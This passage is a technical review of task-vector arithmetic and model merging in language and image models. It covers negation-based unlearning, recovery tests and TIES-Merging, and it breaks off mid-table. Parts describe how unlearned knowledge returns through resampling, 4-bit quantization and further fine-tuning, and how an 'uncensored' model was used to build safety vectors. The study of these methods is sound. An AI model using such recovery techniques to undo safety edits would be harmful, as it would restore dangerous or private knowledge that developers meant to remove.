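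Negation did reasonably well compared with the other methods. Of the six, it made the largest model forget the most on direct questions, though gradient ascent and some newer methods beat it in the smaller models. It ranked in the middle for balancing forgetting, resistance to recovery and general reasoning. Another method, PALU, achieved 93% forgetting in one test but halved the Llama model's score on a set of reasoning problems.

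Results are much worse on an older benchmark, *MUSE*. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained language models with 7 billion weights on news articles or the Harry Potter books, so that they could also train a comparison model without the text to be forgotten. They scored each model on how closely it continued passages from that text word for word, how well it answered questions about them, and how well it answered questions about the retain set. A score of 100 means a perfect match with the correct text.

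| Measure | Before | After negation | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| News: word-for-word recall | 58.4 | 57.2 | 20.8 |
| News: knowledge | 63.9 | 66.2 | 33.1 |
| News: retained knowledge | 55.2 | 55.8 | 55.0 |
| Books: word-for-word recall | 99.8 | 99.7 | 14.3 |
| Books: knowledge | 59.4 | 52.4 | 28.9 |
| Books: retained knowledge | 66.9 | 64.7 | 74.5 |

These scores show almost no forgetting, although the introduction to *MUSE* calls task vectors "especially effective" at removing memorised material. Negation did not improve privacy either. Lee and colleagues measured privacy with a membership inference test, which tries to detect from a model's predictions whether a text was in its training data. Their score is zero for the retrained model and negative when the text is too easy to detect. It was −99.8 for the news articles and −57.5 for the books, both before and after negation. *EvoMU*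 (2026) cautions that this test can give quite different results on different samples of data.

The way Lee and colleagues made the task vector may explain the failure. They took a model that had already learned the text, trained it on the same text for another ten epochs (passes through the data), and subtracted the resulting weight change with λ = 1. A model that can already reproduce a book has very little left to learn from it, so further training produces small gradients. The vector is therefore probably short, and it may not point in the direction in which the model first learned the book. Qian and colleagues used the same formula, but they tried λ = 4 as well as λ = 1 and tuned the training separately for each model. Their facts also came mostly from pretraining, which had left the models with more to learn.

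### Subtracting less of the vector

A task vector trained on unwanted data also contains weight changes that affect the model's performance on other data. *Unmerge* (Tang, Tan and Khanna, 2026) measured this damage in a setting where retraining was feasible. An image model with 100 classes was made to forget groups of five, such as trees. Subtracting the task vector reduced accuracy on the forgotten classes to 2.3%, close to the retrained model's 0%, but accuracy on new test images was only 72.8%, compared with 80.5% for the retrained model.

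Tang and colleagues also measured the distance between images of trees and images of other classes in the layer just before the output. Before unlearning, this distance differed by about 22% from the one in a model retrained without trees. After negation, it differed by 67%. Negation therefore made the model's answers more like the retrained model's, but made its internal features less similar. They note that this measure doesn't show whether someone could still extract the forgotten information from the features.

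They attribute the side effects to overlap between what the model uses for the forgotten classes and what it uses for the rest. Their own method, Unmerge, takes the task vector of the whole training run and finds, in each layer, the main directions that inputs from the forgotten classes occupy. At the optimum, the fraction of the task vector that it removes along each direction is

g = 1 / (1 + γ + pσ²)

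where σ runs from 0, for a direction used only by the forgotten classes, to 1, for one fully shared with the retained classes. The number p sets the penalty for sharing, and γ limits the size of the edit. With p = 9 and γ = 0, for example, Unmerge would remove all of a private direction but only a tenth of a fully shared one. The best version in this test came much closer to retraining, with 0.1% accuracy on the forgotten classes and 79.3% on new images.

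The overlap was greatest in the early layers, which detect edges and textures used to recognize every class. When those layers were left unchanged, the model still forgot as much, and its accuracy on the retained classes and on new images improved by 2 to 5 points.

Unmerge removes what the forgotten examples have in common, which isn't always what the user asked for. When Tang and colleagues used it to forget half of the images in each tree class, accuracy fell on both halves. When they used it to forget a random set of images, it had almost no effect. Negation therefore seems better suited to deleting a concept than to deleting the influence of particular examples.

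Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic*, tried to separate unwanted behaviour from the general ability to follow instructions. They used three versions of Llama 3: the raw pretrained model, the instruction-tuned model, and an "uncensored" model further trained to refuse fewer harmful requests. Subtracting the instruction-tuned weights from the uncensored ones gives the usual task vector, τ. Subtracting the raw weights from the instruction-tuned ones gives an instruction vector, ι. For each layer, they calculated the cosine similarity between ι and ι + τ. They discarded τ in layers where the similarity was 0.95 or more, because they took those layers to serve mainly instruction-following, and subtracted τ in the remaining layers.

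About 10% of the layer vectors survived this filter. Chen and colleagues subtracted them from five other Llama 3 models, adapted to Chinese, Japanese, German, Russian and Thai, and GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. The method reduced harm more than ordinary negation did, and the models did about as well as before on tests in their own languages. In German the rating fell from 3.60 to 2.57. (The paper also states that ratings fell below 2 in every language, which cannot be right for German.)

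It is less clear that the filter identifies instruction-following layers, because the similarity between ι and ι + τ is also high wherever τ is small. If ι and τ are orthogonal in a layer, the similarity is above 0.95 when τ is less than about a third as long as ι. Chen and colleagues may mostly have discarded layers that the uncensored training had hardly changed, which would help explain how they could drop 90% of the layers.

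Accuracy on the forgotten task varied by up to 15 percentage points with fine-tuning settings such as the learning rate, so developers usually train many versions and keep the best. NegMerge, a method from Kim and colleagues, instead combines all 10 to 30 task vectors for the task. It averages the changes to weights that every version moved in the same direction, sets all other changes to zero and subtracts the result.

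In most cases only 5 to 10% of the weights passed this test, but that is far more than would pass by chance, because 30 coin flips all come up the same only about once in 537 million tries. With the smallest CLIP model, NegMerge reduced accuracy on the forgotten tasks to 20.8%, compared with 23.6% for the best single vector, and the two methods lowered ImageNet accuracy by nearly the same amount. Accuracy at recognising car models was 27.4% after subtracting only the changes on which the versions agreed, 31.7% after subtracting the plain average of all the vectors, and 40.2% after subtracting only the changes on which the versions disagreed.

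Adding a task vector to the base model should strengthen the skill. Adding the sparse vector raised accuracy on cars from 59.6% to 87.1%, about as much as adding the best single vector. But ImageNet accuracy fell by 5 points with the sparse vector and by 14 with the single one, so the weights on which all the versions agreed were more specific to cars.

However, NegMerge's advantage depends on the test. Kim and colleagues also had an image classifier forget a random tenth of its training images, then compared it with a model retrained without them. Averaged over four measures, the gap between the two models was 1.07 points for NegMerge and 1.62 for ordinary negation. The difference is small, and there was little to forget, since the retrained model still classified 94.8% of those images correctly. When Tang and colleagues later had models forget whole classes, NegMerge was barely better than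 ordinary negation. It left 3.4% accuracy on the forgotten classes and 73.5% on new images.

### Erased or suppressed?

Anyone who has kept the task vector τ can add λτ back and recover the base model exactly. That isn't evidence against erasure, because τ contains the missing information. A better test is whether someone can restore the behaviour without τ.

Qian and colleagues tried three ways of recovering answers that the models had stopped giving after negation. For direct questions, sampling five answers and accepting any correct one recovered 16 to 33% of the lost answers. Repeating the key words of the question recovered 13 to 30%. Rounding the weights to 4-bit numbers, a common way to make models cheaper to run, recovered 39 to 66%. Answers to indirect questions were usually a little easier to recover.

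Rounding can recover answers because many of the edits to the weights are small. If an edit moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.29, rounding to one decimal place turns both values into 0.3 and the edit disappears. Rounding recovered fewer answers after negation than after gradient ascent and a related method called NPO, where it recovered 78 to 87%. The sampling figures include some lucky guesses, since the recovery rate isn't adjusted for what a model that never knew the facts would get right in five tries. Guessing can't easily explain the effect of rounding, because the model had only one try in that test.

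A more demanding test is to train the model further and see whether the forgotten knowledge returns. Neither *MUSE* nor Qian and colleagues included this test, so the evidence here concerns unlearning methods in general. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), researchers had a Llama model with 3 billion weights forget a set of facts, then fine-tuned it on 10% or 30% of them. The model recovered many of the remaining facts, which were not in the new training data. Even harmless training data restored the target knowledge in most of the models. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) also reports that forgotten content can return after training on separate, harmless data. This is a practical problem because developers often fine-tune a model again after editing it. *MAAT* (2026) negates only the half of a LoRA update most closely tied to the forget set. It includes a repair stage that restores lost abilities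 while penalising any movement of the weights back towards the forgotten task vector.

Later unlearning can undo earlier unlearning too. In *CATA*, Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026) made CLIP forget several classes one after another, and accuracy on the early ones partly recovered after the later requests. They attribute this to sign conflicts, in which edits push the same weight in opposite directions and partly cancel out. Their method stores the negated vector from every request and, for each weight, averages only the changes whose sign matches the majority. This kept accuracy on the forgotten classes close to zero.

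The evidence suggests that subtracting a task vector suppresses facts learned in pretraining, though not just superficially. No recovery method tried on negated models brought back all the answers, so some of the missing knowledge may be gone. There is much less evidence about toxicity and other dispositions. Qian and colleagues exclude harmful behaviours from their benchmark, and a 2026 survey, *Unlearning in LLMs*, lists robustness and guarantees of forgetting among the open questions for methods that edit weights.

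Negation may be good enough for reducing toxicity even if it can be reversed. A company that wants its chatbot to write fewer insults may be satisfied if insults become rare in normal use. But reversibility is a problem when the aim is to remove private records or dangerous knowledge, because someone may try hard to get the information out.

They can also object that recovery after extra training doesn't prove that the knowledge was still there, because a model that never had it could learn it quickly too. *UNO* (2025) tested this with image generators, giving the same 20 examples of the forgotten class to each unlearned model and to a model retrained without that class. With handwritten digits, the unlearned models produced less of the forgotten class than the retrained model. With faces, the unlearned models regained a forgotten attribute more easily than the retrained model learned it,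 which suggests that some trace of it had remained. If an unlearning method removed less, there is less to recover, so *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares methods using models that had forgotten equally well before the extra training.

The best evidence that negation can truly remove knowledge comes from a case in which the model learned the unwanted material in a separate, known round of training. If training on a forget set F and a retain set R changed the original weights θ0 by exactly τF + τR, then subtracting τF would leave θ0 + τR, the same weights that training on R alone would have produced. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) tested a version of this. The researchers trained a model on both sets, then subtracted a vector made by training the original model on F alone. They compared the result with a retrained model using KL divergence, which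 is zero when two models predict the same probabilities. Negation and a related method scored about 2 to 4, while gradient ascent and NPO scored about 5 to 7, even after the researchers tried 32 settings for them. At equal levels of forgetting, negation was about twice as close to the retrained model.

Negation therefore approximates retraining better than the usual alternatives do, but a divergence of 2 to 4 is still well short of a match. The experiment also required a copy of the model from before it learned F. Developers have no such copy when they want to remove something the model learned in pretraining along with everything else.

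## Why does adding weights work at all?

Two task vectors added together in a deep network aren't guaranteed to keep their separate effects, but merged models often keep most of each skill. The natural explanation is that fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, and almost any smooth function is approximately linear over a small change.

### The linear explanation

Write f(x; θ) for the output of a network with weights θ on an input x. Near the base weights θ0, the first-order Taylor formula approximates this output as

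f(x; θ0 + τ) ≈ f(x; θ0) + τ · ∇f(x; θ0)

The gradient ∇f(x; θ0) lists how fast the output changes as each weight moves away from the base model. The dot product multiplies each entry of the task vector by the matching entry of the gradient and adds up the results. Since the gradient doesn't depend on τ, a second task vector just contributes a second term:

f(x; θ0 + τA + τB) ≈ f(x; θ0) + τA · ∇f(x; θ0) + τB · ∇f(x; θ0)

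No term in the formula contains both vectors, so they don't interact. For the two-weight network from the first section, the formula gives the additive prediction of 2.0. The true output is 2.25 because it includes a product term that the formula leaves out.

A linearized model uses the right-hand side of the formula as its output. In such a model, the effects of task vectors add exactly, however long the vectors are. An ordinary network behaves like its linearized version only while its weights stay close to θ0. In theory the match becomes exact for infinitely wide layers, and the weights of real pretrained models often move so little in fine-tuning that it could be close for them too. Wortsman and colleagues and Ilharco and colleagues had both suggested that this near-linear behavior is why combining weights works.

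### Testing the explanation on CLIP

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning stays in the range where the Taylor formula holds. If it does, putting an ordinary task vector into the linearized model should give nearly the same outputs as the fine-tuned network. For three sizes of CLIP on the eight image tasks from Ilharco and colleagues, the linearized models were much less accurate than the fine-tuned ones. For the smallest, ViT-B/32, the published figures imply an average accuracy of about 70% on single tasks, compared with about 93% for the ordinary fine-tuned models. The fine-tuned models' accuracy therefore depended partly on the curvature that the formula ignores.

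This doesn't quite dispose of the linear explanation. Perhaps the nonlinear part of a task vector helps on its own task but plays no role in merging. So the team also merged all eight task vectors in both kinds of model, choosing the best scaling coefficient for each, and repeated the negation test with ImageNet as the control task. The results for ViT-B/32, in per cent, were:

| Model | Accuracy after adding 8 vectors | Normalized accuracy | Target accuracy after negation |
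|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, unedited | 48.4 | – | 48.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.4 | 76.5 | 24.0 |
| Ordinary task vectors in the linearized model | 57.1 | 81.9 | 14.8 |
| Fine-tuning of the linearized model itself | 76.5 | 85.4 | 10.9 |

Linearizing the model after fine-tuning cut the merged accuracy from 71.4% to 57.1%, so merging also relies on the model's nonlinear part. But normalized accuracy rose from 76.5% to 81.9%, and subtracting a vector removed more of the target skill with about the same drop in ImageNet accuracy. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues concluded that the linearized model is worse at each task but better at keeping the tasks from interfering with each other.

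The rise in normalized accuracy is weak support for that conclusion. The base model's 48.4% is already 69% of what the linearized specialists achieve, but only 52% of what the ordinary ones do, so the linearized models start from a much higher normalized accuracy. A fairer measure is the share of the improvement from fine-tuning that survives merging, which was about 51% for the ordinary models and 41% for the linearized ones. The negation result is better evidence, because the linearized model did better in absolute terms.

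### Local effects instead of linear ones

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues proposed weight disentanglement as the property that merging really needs. Suppose tasks A and B have no inputs in common, and let αA and αB be the scaling coefficients. A model is weight disentangled if the output f(x; θ0 + αAτA + αBτB) equals

- f(x; θ0 + αAτA) when x is an input of task A,
- f(x; θ0 + αBτB) when x is an input of task B,
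- f(x; θ0) for any other x.

A task vector's effect has to be local, meaning confined to inputs from its own task, but it need not be linear in the weights. Suppose a network's output is w1²x1 + w2²x2, where traffic signs always have x2 = 0 and satellite images always have x1 = 0. A task vector that moves w1 from 1 to 2 raises the output for a traffic sign with x1 = 1 from 1 to 4. Doubling the vector raises it to 9, where a linear effect would give 7. Neither change affects the output for any satellite image. By contrast, in a network whose output is w1x + w2x, the effects of two vectors add exactly, but each vector changes the output for every nonzero input.

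To measure how far a real model is from the ideal, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues defined the disentanglement error:

ξ(αA, αB) = (share of A's inputs where adding αBτB changes the prediction) + (share of B's inputs where adding αAτA changes the prediction)

The error ranges from 0, when neither vector disturbs the other's task, to 2. For ViT-B/32 it was small near the base weights and grew when both coefficients exceeded 1, which fits the earlier finding that the best λ is usually well below 1. The linearized version of the same model kept the error small over a larger region.

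Saying that a network has weight disentanglement is close to saying that task arithmetic works on it. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues themselves show that the property is equivalent to their formal definition of task arithmetic, and Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) object in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* that it describes the desired outcome without giving a cause. The concept does change the question, from why a deep network would behave linearly to why a weight change learned from one kind of image should not affect how the network handles other kinds.

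### Fine-tuning the linearized model

In the test above, the linearized model used task vectors learned by fine-tuning a different model. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the linearized model directly. Training adjusts τ to lower the loss of f(x; θ0) + τ · ∇f(x; θ0), with ∇f always computed at the base weights θ0.

This recovered most of the lost accuracy on single tasks, and the merged model reached 76.5% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for one made by ordinary fine-tuning. About 68% of the improvement from fine-tuning now survived merging. Negation reduced accuracy on the target task to 10.9% instead of 24.0%. Merged accuracy rose by 5.8 points for the middle-sized CLIP model and 3.4 for the largest, so it seems to help larger models less.

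Linearization requires extra computation, since the merged model also has to run in its linearized form. Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025) measured the time and memory used in training in *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning*. For ViT-B/32, the time per training step rose from 0.37 to 0.70 seconds, and memory use rose from 6.5 to 10.2 gibibytes.

They also found that the benefit did not carry over to language. Merged accuracy after linearized fine-tuning was 64.1% for T5-small, compared with 65.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. It was 74.7% compared with 74.2% for T5-base, and 69.4% compared with 75.4% for T5-large. For negation, the two methods performed almost equally well on T5. A model can therefore merge worse than an ordinary one even if its effects add exactly by construction.

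### Pretraining creates the separation

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues then repeated the addition experiment without pretraining. They took ViT-B/32 with random weights, trained a copy on each of the eight tasks, and added the resulting vectors to the random weights. The separate models averaged 48.5% accuracy. The merged model scored 5.5%, about the same as the untrained network's 5.3%.

Curvature can't fully explain why addition fails for models trained from random weights, even though this training moves the weights much further than fine-tuning does. The linearized version has no curvature, and it still fell from 27.8% on single tasks to 3.8% after addition. Each vector must have been changing the outputs on the other tasks' inputs. Linear behaviour is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for merging, and the locality that merging needs comes from pretraining. Averaging did work for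 the small digit networks from the first section, which had no pretraining, but they were learning the same task, so each could change the outputs on the other's inputs without much harm.

Linearized models also offer a view of what the separation looks like. Their behaviour depends on the neural tangent kernel, which compares two inputs by the dot product of their gradients:

k(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ0) · ∇f(x′; θ0)

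The kernel is large when the same weights push both outputs the same way, and zero when the gradients are orthogonal. After linearized fine-tuning on examples x1 to xn, the output for a new input x is

f(x; θ0) + β1k(x1, x) + … + βnk(xn, x)

where training sets the numbers β1 to βn. If the examples are aerial photographs and the kernel between them and pictures of cars is zero, then training on the photographs cannot change how the model classifies cars.

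Mathematicians split a kernel into eigenfunctions, much as a sound can be split into pure tones. Each eigenfunction is a pattern of changes across all possible inputs, and the model learns a task by combining these patterns. An eigenfunction is localized if it is strong on one task's inputs and close to zero elsewhere. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues proved that task arithmetic works in the linearized model if the model can represent each task using only patterns localized on that task. They looked for such patterns in ViT-B/32 after training it on aerial photographs, using images of cars for comparison. The patterns it used were much stronger on the aerial photographs than on the cars.

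Localized patterns aren't strictly necessary, since patterns that spread over other tasks' inputs can cancel each other out on those inputs. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues left open how pretraining produces localized patterns.

### Proofs for a one-layer transformer

We can learn little about ordinary networks from a proof about linearized models, because the CLIP results showed that the two behave differently. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, avoided linearization by studying a very small transformer, with one layer and one attention head. Transformers are the type of network behind modern language models, and attention heads let them combine information from different parts of their input.

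In every task, the input is a sequence of tokens, which are vectors of length 1. Each task has a pattern μ, and the answer is "yes" if μ occurs more often in the sequence than its opposite, −μ, and "no" otherwise. Other tokens don't affect the answer. The similarity of two tasks is the dot product of their patterns, s = μ1 · μ2. Li and colleagues call two tasks aligned if s is positive, irrelevant if it is zero and contradictory if it is negative.

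They studied the merged model θ0 + τ1 + λτ2. For aligned or irrelevant tasks, they proved that it does both well if

λ ≥ 1 − s + β

where β is a small positive number, as long as λ isn't so large that it harms the first task. Irrelevant tasks need roughly the whole second vector. With a similarity of 0.8, about a fifth of it is enough, because the first vector already does most of the work. For contradictory tasks, no value of λ makes the model good at both.

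Negation has nearly the opposite requirements. If the tasks are irrelevant or contradictory, a negative λ keeps the first task and leaves the model bad at the second, provided that λ isn't too large in magnitude. The more closely two tasks align, the harder it is to lose one and keep the other. However, these proofs start from a base model with small random weights and add only the first task to it. For irrelevant tasks, even λ = 0 counts as successful unlearning, because the model never learned the second task. The theorem therefore guarantees that subtracting τ2 does little harm to the first task, but it doesn't show that subtraction removes a skill the model had.

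Li and colleagues checked the pattern with a larger vision transformer that classified handwritten digits as odd or even. They coloured the digits red or green so that colour gave a clue to the answer. In the first task, 95% of odd digits were red and 95% of even digits were green. They varied the second task and searched for the best λ for merging and for negation. These are the accuracies on the first and second task, in per cent:

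| Colour clue in the second task | Best merge | Best negation |
|---|---|---|
| None (irrelevant) | 91.8 and 88.4 | 95.0 and 50.3 |
| Nearly the same (aligned) | 95.6 and 92.5 | 95.2 and 90.5 |
| Reversed (contradictory) | 79.5 and 62.5 | 94.2 and 5.0 |

The results follow the theory well, but the model that scores 5.0% hasn't forgotten anything, since guessing between odd and even would give 50%. It follows the colour clue from the first task, which is wrong for nearly every digit in the second, so reversing its answers would give 95%. An odd digit is odd in both tasks, so only the shortcuts learned in training conflicted.

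According to the theory, a suitable weighted sum of vectors from known tasks can also solve a new task if its pattern overlaps with the patterns of the known tasks, which gives some theoretical backing to task analogies. For a third colouring of the digits, adding 1.2 times one vector and subtracting 0.6 times another gave 91.7% accuracy, compared with 88.1% for the better of the two vectors alone and 92.2% for fine-tuning on the new task. But Li and colleagues chose the two coefficients by searching for the values that scored best on the new task.

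Their test on a language model used Phi-1.5, which has 1.3 billion weights. They trained it on the first two Harry Potter books and *Pride and Prejudice* together, then subtracted a task vector for the first Harry Potter book, made from the original Phi-1.5. A score for overlap with the real text fell by 37% for the target book, 35% for the second Harry Potter book and 15% for *Pride and Prejudice*. The side effect was larger on the more similar book, as the theory predicts. The theory's precise thresholds for λ can't be assumed to apply to language models, which have many layers, rarely deal with yes-or-no questions, and don't rely on a single pattern to decide which word comes next.

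### Training vectors that stay out of each other's way

In a linearized model, the condition for disentanglement is simple. The vector τA leaves task B alone if

τA · ∇f(x; θ0) = 0 for every input x of task B

and the same has to hold with the tasks swapped. Someone with data from both tasks could train τA with a penalty for breaking this condition. But merging is meant to work without shared data, so researchers have looked for substitutes.

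Iurada and colleagues make the product small by changing only weights whose gradients are already close to zero. They measure the model's sensitivity to each weight as the average squared derivative of an answer's log-probability with respect to that weight. They found that the least sensitive weights are much the same for every task. When they used data from one task to find the least sensitive 10% and set them to zero, the model's accuracy on the other tasks hardly changed. Their method, TaLoS, fine-tunes only the least sensitive 1 to 10% of the weights. The model can still learn a task this way because many of these weights have a slight influence on its output, and their combined effect is large enough.

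With the CLIP model ViT-B/32, TaLoS raised merged accuracy from 71.3% to 79.7%, and a training step took less than half as long as in ordinary fine-tuning. With the large T5 model, it raised merged accuracy from 75.4% to 79.1%. Negation remained difficult for T5. Subtracting a TaLoS vector lowered its accuracy on the target tasks from 51.7% to 37.2%, compared with a drop from 47.7% to 11.0% for the CLIP model. The method assumes that pretraining covered tasks similar to the new ones. Otherwise, a weight that barely affects the output on familiar inputs might matter a great deal for unfamiliar ones.

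Most of the weights that TaLoS selects are in the attention layers. This fits a result in Liu and colleagues' comparison of methods, where fine-tuning only the attention layers of ViT-B/32 gave a merged accuracy of 78.1%, compared with 70.3% for fine-tuning all the weights.

Liu and colleagues attribute disentanglement to a pretrained model using different internal features for different tasks. They treat each column of a weight matrix as one feature. If the output on task B's inputs doesn't depend on a feature, the gradient for that column is zero on those inputs, so task A can change the column without affecting task B. If the two tasks share no features, every term of τA · ∇f(x; θ0) is zero on task B's inputs, because either the gradient is zero or task A left the column unchanged. This proves disentanglement only for linearized models, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks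 usually share features.

They also prove that specialized features would make the columns used by different tasks orthogonal, and they found that most pairs of columns in a CLIP model are at nearly 90 degrees. As with task vectors, this is weak evidence, because random directions would also be at nearly 90 degrees.

Their method, OrthoReg, adds a penalty to the fine-tuning loss. For each weight matrix, with ΔW the change that fine-tuning makes to it, the penalty is

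‖ΔWᵀΔW − I‖²

where I is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero when the columns of ΔW are orthogonal to each other and have length 1. Although it applies within a single task, Liu and colleagues argue that it also makes the vectors of different tasks more nearly orthogonal, and their measurements agree. On ViT-B/32 it raised merged accuracy from 70.3% to 73.4% and normalized accuracy from 77.6% to 93.9%. The second increase is misleading. Dividing one figure by the other shows that the specialists' own accuracy must have dropped from about 91% to 78%. On the largest CLIP model, OrthoReg reached a normalized accuracy of 100.1%, which Liu and colleagues describe as a near-total absence of interference, but there too the specialists had lost about 6 points.

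A later paper from the same group avoids this loss. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Framework for Universal Proxy Regularization in Model Merging*, replace the other tasks' data with a general dataset, which they call a proxy. In its simplest form, their penalty is the average of

‖f(x; θ0 + τ) − f(x; θ0)‖²

over inputs x from the proxy. The model is free to learn its task, but it pays for changing its output on everything else. They prove, again for linearized models, that interference stays low if the proxy's gradients cover the directions in weight space that matter to the other tasks.

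For CLIP they used ImageNet as the proxy. These are rounded results for ViT-B/32, where the specialists' accuracy is an estimate from the merged and normalized figures in each study:

| Training method | Merged accuracy, 8 tasks | Specialists' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 70–71% | 91–93% |
| Linearized fine-tuning | 77% | 90% |
| TaLoS | 80% | 88% |
| OrthoReg | 73% | 78% |
| Penalty for changed outputs on ImageNet | 82% | 91% |

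The penalty barely reduced the specialists' own performance. A related method that uses the other tasks' data reached 86.7%, so using ImageNet as the proxy provided most of the benefit. The choice of proxy mattered, because with images of random noise, merged accuracy was 69.2%, slightly worse than with no penalty. Leaving out the ImageNet classes that most resembled the eight tasks made little difference. A variant for linearized models worked nearly as well with 128 images as with the full dataset.

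The penalty also made merging less sensitive to the scaling coefficient. When Liu and colleagues added all eight ordinary vectors with a coefficient of 1, accuracy fell to 20.1%. With the penalty, it was 75.8%.

### When tasks share their inputs

Weight disentanglement assumes that tasks have separate inputs, but a maths question in French belongs to both the maths task and the French task. Under the definition, the merged model's output should then match the outputs of both the model with only the maths vector and the model with only the French vector. The user instead wants a correct answer in French. Specialized features don't solve this, because the output for that question depends on one set of features, whichever task the question is assigned to.

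On shared inputs, the two effects can at best combine well, so the linear explanation becomes relevant again. But it isn't safe to assume that language models behave linearly. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning doesn't always stay in the linear range, though a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights can keep it there. The proofs by Li and colleagues suit shared inputs better than the other theories do, because they define a task by the pattern that decides the answer and allow patterns to overlap, but they use the least realistic network of all the theories.

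The proxy penalty has produced the best results so far on large language models. Liu and colleagues trained LoRA specialists from the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 on eight language-understanding tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Adding the vectors from ordinary fine-tuning gave an average score of 62.8%. Penalizing changes to the model's internal representation of Wikipedia text raised the score to 74.5%, while the specialists' own scores fell by only about 1 point. When they fine-tuned all the weights of two smaller Llama models on a different set of seven tasks, the penalty added only about 2 points for each model.

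Liu and colleagues tested only skills, and most of these tasks have their own recognisable formats, so a model can learn them without changing how it handles ordinary text. A disposition such as caution is meant to change how the model responds to ordinary text, so the penalty would weaken the disposition along with the interference.

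## How does TIES-Merging resolve sign conflicts?

The proxy penalty and similar methods only help people who train the specialists themselves. Anyone merging models that other people have trained has to deal with conflicts during the merge. The best-known way to do so is TIES-Merging, short for "trim, elect sign and merge". Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) argued in *TIES-Merging* that averaging shrinks important weight changes for two reasons.

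One problem is dilution. Suppose a weight matters a lot to one task and hardly at all to nine others. Fine-tuning might move it by 0.5 in the first model and by tiny, arbitrary amounts in the rest, so the average change is only about 0.05. The other problem is sign conflict. If one model raises a weight by 0.5 and another lowers it by 0.5, the average is zero and the merged model loses both changes. Adding the vectors instead of averaging them solves neither problem. With many vectors, λ usually has to be well below 1, which again shrinks the important changes, and opposite changes still cancel.

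### The three steps

Write τt,i for entry i of the task vector of model t, and n for the number of models.

1. Trim. In each task vector, keep the k% of entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero. The default is k = 20. Call the trimmed vector τ̂t.
2. Elect a sign. For each weight, add up the trimmed entries and take the sign of the total: γi = sign(τ̂1,i + τ̂2,i + … + τ̂n,i).
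3. Take the disjoint mean. If Si is the set of models whose trimmed entry has the sign γi, average those entries only: mi = (1/|Si|) × (the sum of τ̂t,i over the models t in Si).

The merged model's weights are θ0 + λm, with λ = 1 by default. The mean ignores zeros, so a change that survives trimming in only one model keeps its full size.

In this example, three task vectors have five entries each. Trimming keeps the three largest entries in each vector and removes those in brackets.

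| Weight | A | B | C | Plain mean | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| 2 | (−0.1) | (0.05) | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | (−0.05) | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.30 | −0.70 |
| 5 | (0.05) | (0.1) | (0.02) | 0.06 | 0 |

For weight 1, the positive entries total 1.7, which outweighs B's −0.4, so TIES discards B's entry and averages the other two. For weight 4, the negative entries total −1.4, so TIES discards A's 0.5. Both discarded entries had been large enough to survive trimming.

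The plain mean for weight 4 is 0.3 away from C's value, 0.5 from B's and 0.8 from A's. TIES gives a value within 0.1 of both B's and C's but 1.2 away from A's. A task whose sign is not chosen can therefore end up worse off than with averaging, and the method relies on the gains to the other tasks outweighing that loss.

At weight 2, A's −0.1 and C's 0.1 are the same size, but trimming keeps only C's because it ranks each entry against the rest of its own vector.

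The elected sign for each weight is the sign of the sum of the trimmed vectors, so adding those vectors would move the weight in the same direction as TIES does. The election only affects how far the weight moves. Because the result isn't a scaled sum of the original vectors, an additive prediction is the wrong test for a TIES merge, as a later section explains.

### Evidence that large changes and their signs matter

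Yadav and colleagues mostly tested the underlying ideas on eleven specialists made from T0-3B, a language model with 3 billion weights. They trained these with (IA)³, which freezes the model's weights and learns factors that scale some of its intermediate results. This method learns even fewer numbers than LoRA.

Keeping only the largest 20% of entries in each vector gave about the same average performance as keeping all of them. When the team randomly flipped the signs of these large entries, performance fell steadily as they flipped more, and the final drop was very large. Flipping the signs of the other 80% had little effect.

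This is good evidence that a merge should preserve large changes, but also evidence against overriding them. In the example above, A had learned to raise weight 4 by 0.5, but the merged model lowers it by 0.7. For A, this is much like having the sign of a large entry flipped.

After trimming, sign conflicts appeared even between two models, and they became more common as the number of models rose from two to eleven. Some of this increase is due to chance, because eleven random signs are far less likely than two to all match. But ten public BERT models fine-tuned on the same task had about as many conflicts as models fine-tuned on different tasks. Yadav and colleagues suspect that large networks contain many sets of weights that could do the same job, so that separate training runs push the same weight in different directions. If so, a sign conflict between two models doesn't mean that their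 tasks conflict.

How the models were trained also affects how often their signs conflict. In *PACT* (2026), several copies of a medical-diagnosis model trained separately from a common start. As they trained, the share of surviving entries with a sign conflict rose from 19.8% to 38.0%, and the average cosine similarity between their task vectors fell from 0.61 to 0.18. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) found fewer sign conflicts after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, than after training on example answers. The difference was greatest among the largest weight changes.

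### How much TIES improves on addition

Yadav and colleagues compared TIES with other merging methods on the eleven (IA)³ specialists, on seven language tasks with T5, and on the eight image tasks with CLIP. "Tuned" means that they chose the settings on held-out validation data. "Default" means λ = 0.4 for task arithmetic, and k = 20 and λ = 1 for TIES. These are the average scores, in per cent:

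| Model | (IA)³ | T5-Base | T5-Large | CLIP ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate specialists | 71.4 | 82.8 | 88.8 | 90.5 | 94.2 |
| Joint training | 73.1 | 83.6 | 88.1 | 88.9 | 93.5 |
| Task arithmetic, tuned | 63.9 | 73.2 | 73.3 | 70.1 | 84.5 |
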